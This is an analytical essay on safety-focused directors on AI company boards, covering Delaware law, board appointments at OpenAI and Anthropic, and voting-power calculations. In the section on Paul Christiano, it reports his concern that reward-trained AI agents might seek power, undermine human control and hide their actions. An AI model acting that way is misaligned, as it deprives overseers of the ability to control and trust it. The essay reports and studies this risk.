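# Safety-focused directors on AI company boards and the risk of a single deciding vote

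## What a director can decide, and who chooses directors

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a corporation. Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems rely on their boards as a safeguard, because directors can stop executives from releasing a system that could do serious harm. But boards decide by vote, and directors may well disagree about a dangerous release, since it may also be worth a great deal of money. If they split evenly, one person decides, so it matters for safety who that person is, who appointed them and who can remove them.

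A *safety-focused director* is a board member appointed or assigned to weigh the risks of AI against commercial aims. A *swing director* is the member whose vote decides the outcome, given how the others vote. One person can be both, but a swing director may also have no settled view on AI risk.

### What boards do, and what they leave to others

Most of the relevant rules come from Delaware law, because the companies are incorporated there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, lists Delaware as the state of incorporation, and OpenAI's operating company is also a Delaware corporation. Many of these rules are defaults that a company can replace in its certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) or its bylaws (its internal rulebook).

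Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board. In sizable companies, the board oversees the business and officers manage it. Directors typically choose and dismiss the chief executive, approve mergers and large financings, and set up committees. Officers do nearly everything else, including launching products. Section 141 doesn't require board approval for a launch, so a director who wants to stop one needs either an internal rule that requires the board's consent or enough votes to intervene. The most drastic intervention is to replace the chief executive, as OpenAI's board tried to do with Sam Altman in November 2023.

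The people who elect directors have less direct influence over a company than the directors do. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust can elect and remove those directors, but only the board can fire the chief executive.

Directors also depend on the officers for most of what they know. Delaware law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. A board that approves a release because of a mistaken internal safety report therefore faces little legal risk. However, Section 220, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, entitles any director to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company objects, it has to prove that the purpose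 is improper. This right is useful to a director who suspects a problem and knows which records to ask for.

A recent lawsuit about MPower Financing, a student lender, shows how far a board can go without the agreement of a company's owners. In early 2025 MPower was short of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would raise their combined holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P*, Cook (2026) described what followed, taking the complaint's allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage. The board handed the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. Two groups of stockholders, who together owned more than half the company, sent letters objecting and asking for a stockholder vote. The committee approved the financing eight days after the second letter, and the stockholders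 never voted on it.

### How boards count votes

A board can act only if a *quorum*, the minimum number of directors for a valid meeting, is present. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the total number of directors. A motion then passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, which can be fewer than a majority of all directors.

On a board of seven with a quorum of four, a motion needs a majority of the directors present. Three votes can bind the company when four or five directors attend, but it takes four votes when six or seven attend. If the only absent director is a supporter of the motion, the motion loses a vote and still needs four. An abstention has the same effect at a full meeting because the abstaining director counts as present, so a motion with three votes in favour, two against and two abstentions fails. A tied motion also fails, so if the board ties on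 halting a release, the release proceeds as planned.

Companies can change these rules. Unless the certificate forbids it, bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as a third of the board, so two directors on a board of seven could pass a motion at a meeting of three. The certificate or bylaws can also require more than a simple majority. The certificate can give some directors more votes than others, so a count of directors is of little use without reading it.

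Boards can also act without meeting, by *written consent*, but only if every director agrees. If one refuses, the board has to meet to act, which gives a lone dissenter a chance to argue against the measure but not to block it. Stockholders don't need unanimity. Under section 228, holders of enough votes to pass a measure at a meeting can approve it by signing a written consent, without prior notice to the other stockholders, unless the certificate of incorporation takes that power away.

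A *committee* is a group of one or more directors to whom the board delegates some of its authority. Under the rules for companies formed since July 1996, a committee can exercise nearly all the board's powers if the board or the bylaws grant them. It cannot amend the bylaws or approve matters that by law need a stockholder vote, such as a merger. Each committee has its own quorum and majority. On a committee of two, the default for both is two, so each member has a veto. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, lists two members on Anthropic's safety and risk committee. A veto on such a committee can stop the company only if the company needs the committee's approval to proceed.

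Some boards also admit a *non-voting observer* to their meetings. Delaware's quorum and majority rules count only directors, so an observer affects neither. The inspection right in section 220(d) is also limited to directors, so what an observer sees depends on what the company has agreed to show.

If a board is too divided to act, any stockholder can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint a custodian under section 226. The deadlock must threaten the business with irreparable injury, and the stockholders must be unable to end it themselves. The custodian's task is to continue the business, so a deadlock may not keep a dangerous product off the market.

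### Who elects directors

In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the board at an annual meeting, with one vote per share unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, so whoever controls a majority of the votes can fill every seat. The certificate can limit this power by allowing cumulative voting, which gives each holder as many votes per share as there are seats and lets them cast all their votes for one candidate. On a board of seven, a holder with just over an eighth of the votes can then guarantee the election of one director.

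The other way around majority rule is to issue separate classes of stock. A certificate can give the holders of one class the sole right to elect certain directors, called *class-elected directors*. The class need not have much economic value. Anthropic's trust votes through Class T stock. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the arrangement as the company's outside counsel, describe those shares in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as few in number with limited economic rights, yet the shares carry the power to elect a majority of the board. NDTV Profit reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the remaining seats. Under the plurality rule, people who buy Anthropic's shares on the stock market therefore cannot elect any director by themselves.

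Investors may also negotiate contracts that give them board seats, usually when a company needs their money. The investors who rescued MPower got the right to appoint a total of seven directors, and a veto over changes to the board's size and over the hiring and firing of managers.

A nonprofit has no stockholders, so Delaware's statute puts the corporation's "members" in their place and leaves much of the detail to its certificate and bylaws. In many nonprofits, the sitting directors choose their own successors. Morley and colleagues give hospitals as the familiar example, and Anthropic's trustees now pick new trustees in the same way. OpenAI's board in 2023 was a nonprofit board, and Confino (2023) reported in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on it or any way to vote its members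 out. A board of this kind is as hard for outsiders to correct as it is to capture, and a one-vote majority can become permanent because it picks the replacement each time someone leaves.

A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose and with the interests of those it affects. The public has no say in choosing those directors, despite the name. Under section 361, in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC follows general corporate law except where the subchapter adds or changes something, and the subchapter doesn't change how directors are elected. If a PBC has ordinary shares, its investors elect the board. The PBC form has no mechanism for filling seats with people who care about the mission, so Anthropic added a trust on top of it, and OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge of appointing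 its PBC's directors.

### Vacancies and removal

Between elections, directors have a good deal of control over who joins the board. Under section 223, a majority of the directors in office, or a sole remaining director, can fill an empty or newly created seat, even if too few directors remain for a quorum.

When the remaining directors fill vacancies, each departure from a closely divided board both removes a vote and affects who can choose the replacement. Suppose seven directors lean four to three towards caution. If one of the three leaves, the four can choose the replacement and increase their majority to five. If one of the four leaves, the board is split three to three, and neither side can fill the seat unless a director votes with the other side or the stockholders intervene. As a partial check, holders of 10% of the voting stock can ask the court to order an election when the remaining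 directors make up less than a majority of the full board.

When a seat belongs to a class of stock, the remaining directors from that class fill any vacancy, and the rest of the board has no default right to do so. A trust or founder who holds such a class therefore need not worry about losing the seat to opponents when a director resigns.

Ordinary directors are most vulnerable to removal. By default, holders of a majority of the shares can dismiss any director by written consent, without calling a meeting. They can do so with or without *cause* (misconduct or incapacity, rather than mere disagreement). *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Laster, 2013) concerned Eldon Klaassen, a chief executive who held most of his company's voting power and was fighting his own dismissal. He claimed to have removed two directors by signing a consent, and to have filled their seats and a third, vacant one. He sued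 under section 225, which lets the Court of Chancery decide who validly holds an office when more than one person claims it.

If a class of stock elects a director, only holders of that class can remove that director without cause. Section 141 gives stockholders, not other directors, the power to remove a director, so an ordinary board cannot vote out a troublesome member. A nonprofit board that chooses its own members may be able to, depending on its rules. Companies can also change the removal rules. If a company staggers board terms, for instance, stockholders can by default remove directors only for cause.

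### What directors owe, and to whom

Every director has a duty of care, which roughly means being well informed before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the corporation's interests ahead of their own. The purpose these duties are meant to serve depends on the kind of corporation.

Cook restates the settled rule that directors of an ordinary company must seek to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. Under this rule, a director can vote to hold back a dangerous system solely because a catastrophe would be very bad for the share price. Caution is harder to justify when the harm would fall on outsiders and the company would still gain.

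Directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the certificate. The statute assigns no weights to the three. Anthropic's public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

No case law directly addressed how a court would police that balance until July 2026, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. The first decision came in the case of MPower, which is a PBC. When directors sell control of an ordinary company, they must get the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to pursue price alone. He then applied section 365(b) to dismiss the claims. Under that section,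 directors are deemed to have met their duties if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, compare this to the business judgment rule, the courts' general practice of deferring to directors who decide honestly and with care.

Cook is one trial-court ruling about a financing. The plaintiffs had conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its search for a better offer. Cook also left open whether a stricter test might apply to some sales of control. But the wording of section 365(b) covers any decision that involves the balance, and a decision to release or withhold an AI system surely does. If so, the law protects an informed PBC director who votes to halt a release for safety reasons, and equally protects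 one who votes to go ahead. Owning stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict under the PBC rules. The duty permits caution but requires little of it, so the outcome depends heavily on who the directors are.

A nonprofit's directors serve its mission and have no stockholders whose interests they must weigh against it. OpenAI wrote in its charter, a public statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," but humanity has no legal power to vote for directors or sue to enforce that duty.

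The public also cannot sue to enforce a PBC's balancing requirement. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit, and section 367 allows only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares to sue over the balancing requirement. For a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation The Standard says is expected for Anthropic, 2% would be worth $30 billion. After a listing, a stockholder would need only $2 million worth, or about 0.00013% of the company, to sue, but the suit would still face the limits in section 365(b).

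## How safety-focused directors get their seats

Safety-focused directors have joined AI company boards by several routes, even though whoever fills a seat can usually choose someone who has never thought about AI risk. The route affects whose goodwill a director needs afterwards and who will choose their successor.

### A seat that came with a grant

When OpenAI was a young nonprofit lab, it asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a broader arrangement (Open Philanthropy, 2017). It would give $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would jointly oversee the lab's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what their developers intend),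 analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the research its money would fund. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, already advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

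What OpenAI gained is less clear. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted something else, most obviously the public backing of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. His premise has some support, since Open Philanthropy noted on the grant page that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue. But Open Philanthropy also hoped that a partnership with a leading lab would give work on AI risk more legitimacy, so each organization may have been endorsing the other.

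The grant page describes a review after three years to consider renewal. It mentions no right to keep the seat once the money ran out or to name Karnofsky's successor, but he stayed for more than a year beyond the three-year term. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Loeber used archived web pages and OpenAI's tax filings to reconstruct who served when, and he dates Karnofsky's resignation to autumn 2021. Karnofsky cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic.

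Helen Toner joined the board that September. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was now director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Because she and Karnofsky had a shared past and his seat appeared to be permanent, Loeber inferred that he had picked her to take it over. The Financial Times interview *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup* supports part of this, reporting that Karnofsky was looking for a replacement and invited her to join.

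The claim that Karnofsky had the power to fill the seat himself is still an inference. A commenter on Loeber's timeline argued that the agreement behind the seat had expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but could not have forced her onto the board. This fits the grant's three-year term. OpenAI (2021) presented the appointment as its own decision, citing Toner's expertise in AI policy and her emphasis on safety, and did not mention Karnofsky or a reserved seat. If the commenter is right, Toner depended on her fellow directors for her seat from her first day, and Open Philanthropy could not have replaced her if they had pushed her out.

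### Invitation by founders or sitting directors

Other OpenAI directors seem to have joined because someone already in charge asked them to. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who later voted with Toner to dismiss Sam Altman, may be one of them, but there is little evidence. Loeber found her name in OpenAI's 2018 tax filing but no source on when or how she joined.

Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, testified in court that Altman invited her onto OpenAI's board, which she joined in 2020 (Local News Matters, 2026). After Musk left the board in 2018, she had asked him whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI's founders to keep information flowing, and he said yes. Altman therefore invited someone with ties to a departed rival, so a founder who chooses directors can't be sure they will be allies.

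Founders who invite a director offer a role in an important project and usually want skills or reputation in return. When Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined OpenAI's board in May 2021, the company said its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology (OpenAI, 2021). An invited director has no outside backer, and if the board chooses its own members, the remaining directors also choose that director's successor.

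This arrangement can screen out people who are likely to object. Toner told the Financial Times that she thought the board had been "filtering heavily" for someone agreeable and practical who would not cause too much trouble. If she was right, seeming easy to work with improved a safety-focused candidate's chances. The filter wasn't reliable, since Toner voted to dismiss the chief executive two years after joining the board.

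When a board chooses its own members, divided directors may also be unable to agree on anyone to invite. Three OpenAI directors left in 2023, and the board did not replace them. According to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted in Willison (2023), expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing like-minded directors. Gwern suggests that the other directors knew this and so could not agree on new members. Gwern was guessing at motives, but the explanation fits the way such boards fill their seats.

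Sitting directors sometimes look for safety expertise when they fill a seat. In August 2024, OpenAI appointed Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, citing his expertise in AI safety and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). It also put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which he now chairs. Altman had already rejoined the board, so safety specialists could still be appointed this way after his return.

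### Seats that depend on outsiders

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company, so candidates for the board seats the trust fills do not need to offer them money or connections. The trust also chooses these directors' successors. A director appointed this way needs to keep the trustees' confidence but does not need the chief executive's approval.

The trustees can choose directors from outside AI safety, and they have done so. According to Anthropic, the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave trust-appointed directors their majority. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, described its role as choosing directors who will responsibly balance the company's commitment to stockholders with its public benefit mission, which is a broader task than finding people who worry about dangerous systems.

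A regulator can also shape a board when a company needs its consent, or at least needs it not to sue. The regulator may ask for a seat with a safety role, or for a *separation rule*, which limits how many directors a supervising board can share with the board of the company it supervises. The company still chooses the director and any successor, within the agreed terms. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's operating company, credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware with helping to strengthen its governance during a year of reviews connected with the company's 2025 restructuring. A director protected by such terms depends on the regulator to keep enforcing them after the company gets what it wanted.

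### The appointment of Paul Christiano

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher who had shared a house with Karnofsky in 2017, would join its board and the SSC. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method that trains models on people's judgements of their outputs. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, where he worked on evaluating advanced models.

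Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and OpenAI. But according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he is a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer at the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC.

Axios linked the timing of Christiano's appointment to warnings from AI leaders that AI was advancing faster than people could make it safe. Neither the OpenAI Foundation nor Christiano gave public pressure as the reason in their statements, so its influence is an inference from the timing. The Foundation did treat his doubts as a qualification, calling him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and saying its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

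In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model.

Christiano's argument starts with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate this research within 18 months, while he thought it could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. Once it happened, better algorithms would produce more and better automated researchers, who would improve the algorithms further. If that feedback were strong enough, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language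 models, was invented. Developers also train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they had done. He took recent incidents as evidence that this danger was more than theoretical.

He joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it responded well. He thought a developer could do a good deal alone by improving its safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about risk. But he also thought that reaching an acceptable level of risk would take coordination within and between countries, which no company director can provide.

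A company that appoints a critic gains credibility, much as Hoffman thought OpenAI had in 2017. Christiano tried to limit this by writing that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Some people will still read the appointment as an endorsement. A public resignation would embarrass OpenAI, which gives him some leverage, but he could use it only once. Otherwise, he depends on the other directors' votes and on what the company shows him. The announcement does not reserve the seat for another safety specialist after he leaves.

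Christiano keeps his post as a government adviser. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals prevent him from helping the government assess a company he helps govern, or its competitors, and leave him free to act on the board. The government also loses his help with evaluations, which had been a large part of his work there.

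### Three tests of a safety-focused director

A director's *expertise* is what they know, their *mandate* is what they were chosen or assigned to do, and their *financial independence* means they don't stand to gain or lose money from the board's decision. A director can easily have one or two of these without the rest, though people often treat them as one quality. Only the mandate makes someone a safety-focused director. Expertise and independence affect how well they are likely to do the job.

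Karnofsky had the clearest safety mandate of OpenAI's early directors because, according to the grant page, he would share in overseeing safety. Toner's mandate was more general. Courthouse News reported her testimony that the nonprofit's original mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, was "deeply related" to safety. But every director of the nonprofit served that mission, so it doesn't distinguish her from the others. OpenAI provided better evidence when it gave her emphasis on safety as a reason for choosing her.

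A company may put one of its own safety researchers on the board. If Christiano had held a seat while he led alignment research at OpenAI, he would have had the expertise, and the board could have given him the mandate, but he would have been supervising a chief executive who could fire him. If he held equity, he would also have had money at stake in each release. An employee does have the advantage over an outsider of seeing the work first-hand instead of through reports from management. Such a researcher can be a useful safety-focused director, but relying on their vote in a serious conflict with the chief executive would be risky.

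Narasimhan is harder to classify as safety-focused. Anthropic says he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, compared that work to getting powerful new technology to people "safely and at scale". He has experience managing risk, but he gained it as the head of a company seeking approval, in an industry where someone else makes the final decision. Anthropic also stressed his belief in what AI can do for healthcare, which is as much a commercial reason as a safety one. Like all directors of a public benefit corporation, he has a duty to balance profit and mission. On the stated reasons alone, he is a trust-appointed director with relevant experience, and calling him safety-focused would stretch the term. The trustees have no financial stake, but that doesn't show whether he has one.

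Christiano, a technical expert, shows why the definition has to name a particular board. He is a safety-focused director of the Foundation, where he votes and sits on the committee responsible for safety, but he is a non-voting observer, not a director, on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. His financial independence is uncertain because the announcement covers his government recusals but not whether he still holds any interest in OpenAI from his years as an employee.

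Directors can lack independence in other ways. Toner told the Financial Times that Altman had claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI while he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund he had raised from outside investors. Loeber objected that Adam D'Angelo, another director, was building Poe, a chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI. A director with a stake in a competitor might gain from a delay that has nothing to do with safety. Karnofsky's marriage to a founder of Anthropic created a similar problem, which a check of his own shareholdings might have missed.

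### Board experience or safety expertise

After Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, some of OpenAI's supporters blamed the kind of people who had sat on the board. Vinod Khosla, an early investor, accused the directors of misapplying the "religion" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk (Fortune, 2023). Toner and McCauley both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy, and Loeber thought this made their votes predictably similar. Shared membership is weak evidence of how two people will vote, but a company that recruits its safety experts from one small community risks choosing directors with the same opinions.

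The best argument for directors with general governance experience is that the hardest part of the job may be making decisions that won't be reversed. Toner said, according to Fortune, that the board acted to protect its ability to supervise the company, not to slow OpenAI's work. If so, it was doing ordinary board business and did it badly. Altman was back within five days. Bret Taylor, who became chair afterwards, told the Financial Times that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Toner had not expected senior staff to change sides. A more experienced board might have sounded out senior managers first, or avoided acting while employees were waiting to sell shares. Boards can also hire technical advisers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on them in good faith.

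OpenAI chose experienced people for its board after the crisis. Fortune (2023) reported that the first two new directors were Taylor, a former chair of Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. It also described the new board as more favourable to Altman, so their selection is weak evidence of which skills help a board supervise him.

The argument for putting safety experts on the board is that directors depend heavily on management. A director who can't judge a safety evaluation has to trust the executives who present it, or know enough to ask an outside expert the right questions. In a podcast cited by the Financial Times, Toner alleged that Altman had misled the board "on multiple occasions" about the company's safety processes. A specialist is more likely to notice when a process sounds inadequate or a test is missing. If Christiano is right about how fast automated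 research could move, there may also be no time to commission a report. But expertise is of little use without information. Toner knew a good deal about AI policy and still learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The events of 2023 support the first argument more than they weaken the second. The board could not make its decision hold, but that decision was not about whether a particular system was safe to release. Nobody knows how a board of generalists would handle that question. A full board that may have to replace a chief executive needs people who have been through such fights, while a committee like the SSC has to judge technical evidence, and an experienced director who can't understand it adds little there.

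## When one director's vote decides

A safety-focused director who persuades nobody still has one vote, but whether it changes the outcome depends on how the other directors vote. On a board of seven, the director cannot stop a system's release by voting if the other six want it, but has the deciding vote if they split three to three.

### What makes a vote pivotal

A director is *pivotal* on a motion if changing only that director's vote would change the result. When all seven members of a board vote, a motion needs four votes, so a director is pivotal exactly when the other six split evenly. On a board of six, the number of other voters is odd. In that case, as *Voting power and Qualified Majority Voting with a "no vote" option* (2008) explains, the remaining voter decides when the others cast one more vote for the motion than against it. With three in favour and two against, the sixth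 vote either carries the motion or produces a tie, and a tied motion fails.

Several directors can be pivotal at once. If a motion passes by four votes to three, any of the four could have defeated it by switching, so all four are pivotal. If it passes by five to two, nobody is. People usually call one of the four the swing director because that person's vote was in doubt beforehand, but all four votes were equally necessary. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, and all four were pivotal, assuming they needed a majority of the full board.

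To work out how often a director will be pivotal, one needs some assumption about the others. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, made the simplest one in 1946. As Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe it, he treated each of the other voters as if they were tossing a fair coin, independently of everyone else. Six coin tosses can come out in 64 equally likely ways, and in 20 of those there are three heads and three tails. The chance that the seventh director is pivotal is the number of even splits divided by the number of possible outcomes:

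$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{2^6} = \frac{20}{64} \approx 31\%$$

The same calculation gives a 37.5% chance for a board of five and 21% for a board of fifteen. The chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the board's size, so halving it would take a board about four times as large.

Penrose also showed that, under his assumption, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is 50% plus half of this figure, the probability of being pivotal. For a director on a board of seven, that comes to about 66%. A director whose vote never mattered would still be on the winning side 50% of the time, so a record of winning votes is poor evidence of influence.

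The 31% figure assumes that the other six directors vote by coin toss. Real directors have opinions, which can greatly change how often the seventh director's single vote decides the outcome. If each of the six is independently 80% likely to support a release, they split evenly only 8% of the time. If they form two blocs of three that always oppose each other, they split evenly every time, so the seventh director always decides. If each bloc votes together but chooses its position by its own coin toss, the blocs disagree half the time, and the seventh director decides only then.

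### Measuring the power of a bloc

*Power indices* extend this reasoning to blocs of different sizes. Suppose a board of six has a bloc of three directors, a bloc of two and one director who votes alone, and a motion needs four votes.

The *Banzhaf index* measures how often each bloc is essential to a winning combination. A motion can pass with the votes of the three and the two, the three and the one, or everybody. The bloc of three is essential to all of these combinations, because the others have only three votes together. The pair is essential only to the first combination, and the lone director only to the second. That makes five essential positions, so the index is 3/5 for the bloc of three and 1/5 each for the pair and the lone director.

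The *Shapley-Shubik index* assumes that the blocs join in support of a motion one at a time, and credits whichever bloc brings the total to four. The bloc of three is pivotal in four of the six possible orders, those where it joins second or third. When it joins first, the next to join supplies the missing vote, which is the pair in one order and the lone director in the other. The index is therefore 2/3 for the bloc of three and 1/6 each for the pair and the lone director. A third measure, the Johnston index, gives one unit of power to each winning combination that a defection could break, and divides it equally among the members whose defection would break it, as *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) explains. It gives the same fractions here.

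All three indices give the pair no more power than the lone director. A company that went from one safety-focused director to two on such a board might therefore have given them no more power as a bloc. The bloc of three is much stronger than its half of the seats suggests, since nothing can pass without it. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, gives a similar example, in which three voters hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes but have equal power because any two of them make a majority. On a board of seven divided three, three and one, the lone director has as much power as either bloc for the same reason.

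Napel warns against reading the normalised Banzhaf figures, which add up to one, as probabilities. In the example with six directors, if each bloc decides its vote by a coin toss, the bloc of three is pivotal 75% of the time, and the pair and the lone director 25% each. These percentages measure how likely each bloc is to affect the outcome.

The two main indices also rest on different ideas of power. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish a voter's influence over the outcome, which Penrose was measuring, from a voter's expected share of a prize that the winners divide, which was Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's starting point. The second idea fits a dangerous release poorly, because the release could harm everyone, including the directors who voted against it. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the Shapley-Shubik index gives every voter the same score whether a motion needs a majority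 or unanimity. On a board of seven, each director scores 1/7 under both rules, but under Penrose's assumption the chance of being pivotal falls from 31% under majority rule to less than 2% under unanimity.

Another interpretation of the Shapley-Shubik index is more useful here. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) sets out Philip Straffin's result that the index equals a voter's chance of being pivotal if all voters share one unknown probability of voting yes, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. On a board of seven, that chance is 1/7, or 14%, less than half the figure for independent coin tosses. Directors read the same papers and hear each other's arguments before they vote, so 14% may be the better rough guess for a board without fixed blocs.

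### Persuasion, pressure and the agenda

Both indices depend only on the voting rule and the sizes of the blocs. Critics have objected that such a theory can neither predict nor explain what real voters do. *In Defence of Voting Power Analysis* replies that the theory is meant only to measure the power that the rules give a voter before anything is known about the people or the question. Napel accepts that in an actual decision, shared interests, rhetorical skill and personal friendships may matter more than the rules. The defence is reasonable, but it means the indices can only be used to compare board designs, not to predict whether a particular director will win a particular vote.

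Persuasion can give a director far more power than a voting-power index measures. A director who understands a safety evaluation and convinces two colleagues has in effect cast three votes. But pressure from a chief executive with one vote, or none, may sway several directors who depend on the executive for information or goodwill.

Whoever sets the agenda decides which questions directors vote on. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach examined the minutes of board and committee meetings and found that directors considered only one option on 99% of issues. The directors disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time and asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues. The minutes came from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake, so the numbers may not carry over to an AI company. The low rate of disagreement also doesn't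 necessarily mean that directors had little influence, since executives may drop proposals they expect to lose. But if AI company boards work similarly, a safety-focused director will rarely be choosing between releasing a system now and releasing it after three more months of tests, unless that director proposes the delay.

### The value of a spare vote

If a board of seven has exactly four safety-focused directors and the other three always vote against halting a release, a halt requires all four to hold firm. If each does so with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The four would therefore fail to halt a release about a third of the time.

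A fifth safety-focused director makes a large difference, because the group can now lose one vote. For a group of *n* such directors, one adds up the chances that exactly four, exactly five and so on up to all *n* hold firm:

$$\sum_{k=4}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{\,n-k}$$

The total is 92% with five directors and 98% with six. Four directors would reach 92% only if each held firm almost 98% of the time. Finding a fifth director as dependable as the first four is surely easier than finding four who almost never give way.

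The spare-vote calculation is closely related to the Condorcet Jury Theorem and, like it, assumes that voters judge independently. Under the theorem, if each voter is also more likely to be right than wrong, the majority vote of a large group is almost certain to be right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions and warns that correlated errors can erode or even reverse the advantage of majority voting.

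### When directors face the same pressure

Directors' votes are unlikely to be independent. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists deliberation, common sources of information and strategic voting as reasons votes are correlated, and notes that adding voters achieves little if they would all vote the same way. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* also questions whether the model of independent voters fits many real voting systems. At an AI company, a misleading safety report, a threat by employees to resign or a threat by investors to withdraw would reach every director on the same day.

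*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) uses the extreme case in which everybody always votes the same way to show how the jury theorem fails. If safety-focused directors each hold firm 90% of the time but always vote the same way, the group succeeds 90% of the time, however large it is.

In a milder, more realistic case, heavy pressure in one vote out of ten leaves each director with an even chance of holding firm. In the other nine, each holds firm about 94% of the time, which keeps the average at 90%. The table compares the chance of getting four votes for a halt under the three assumptions.

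| Safety-focused directors | Independent votes | Occasional heavy pressure | All vote alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 72% | 90% |
| 5 | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| 6 | 98% | 93% | 90% |

Shared pressure helps the group of four, because their lapses tend to fall in the same votes instead of spoiling different ones. But it hurts the group of six, which fails about 1.6% of the time when directors vote independently and about 6.8% of the time with occasional heavy pressure. The 6.8% figure understates the problem if the votes that matter most for safety also attract the heaviest pressure, because under heavy pressure the group of six gets the four votes it needs only about a third of the time.

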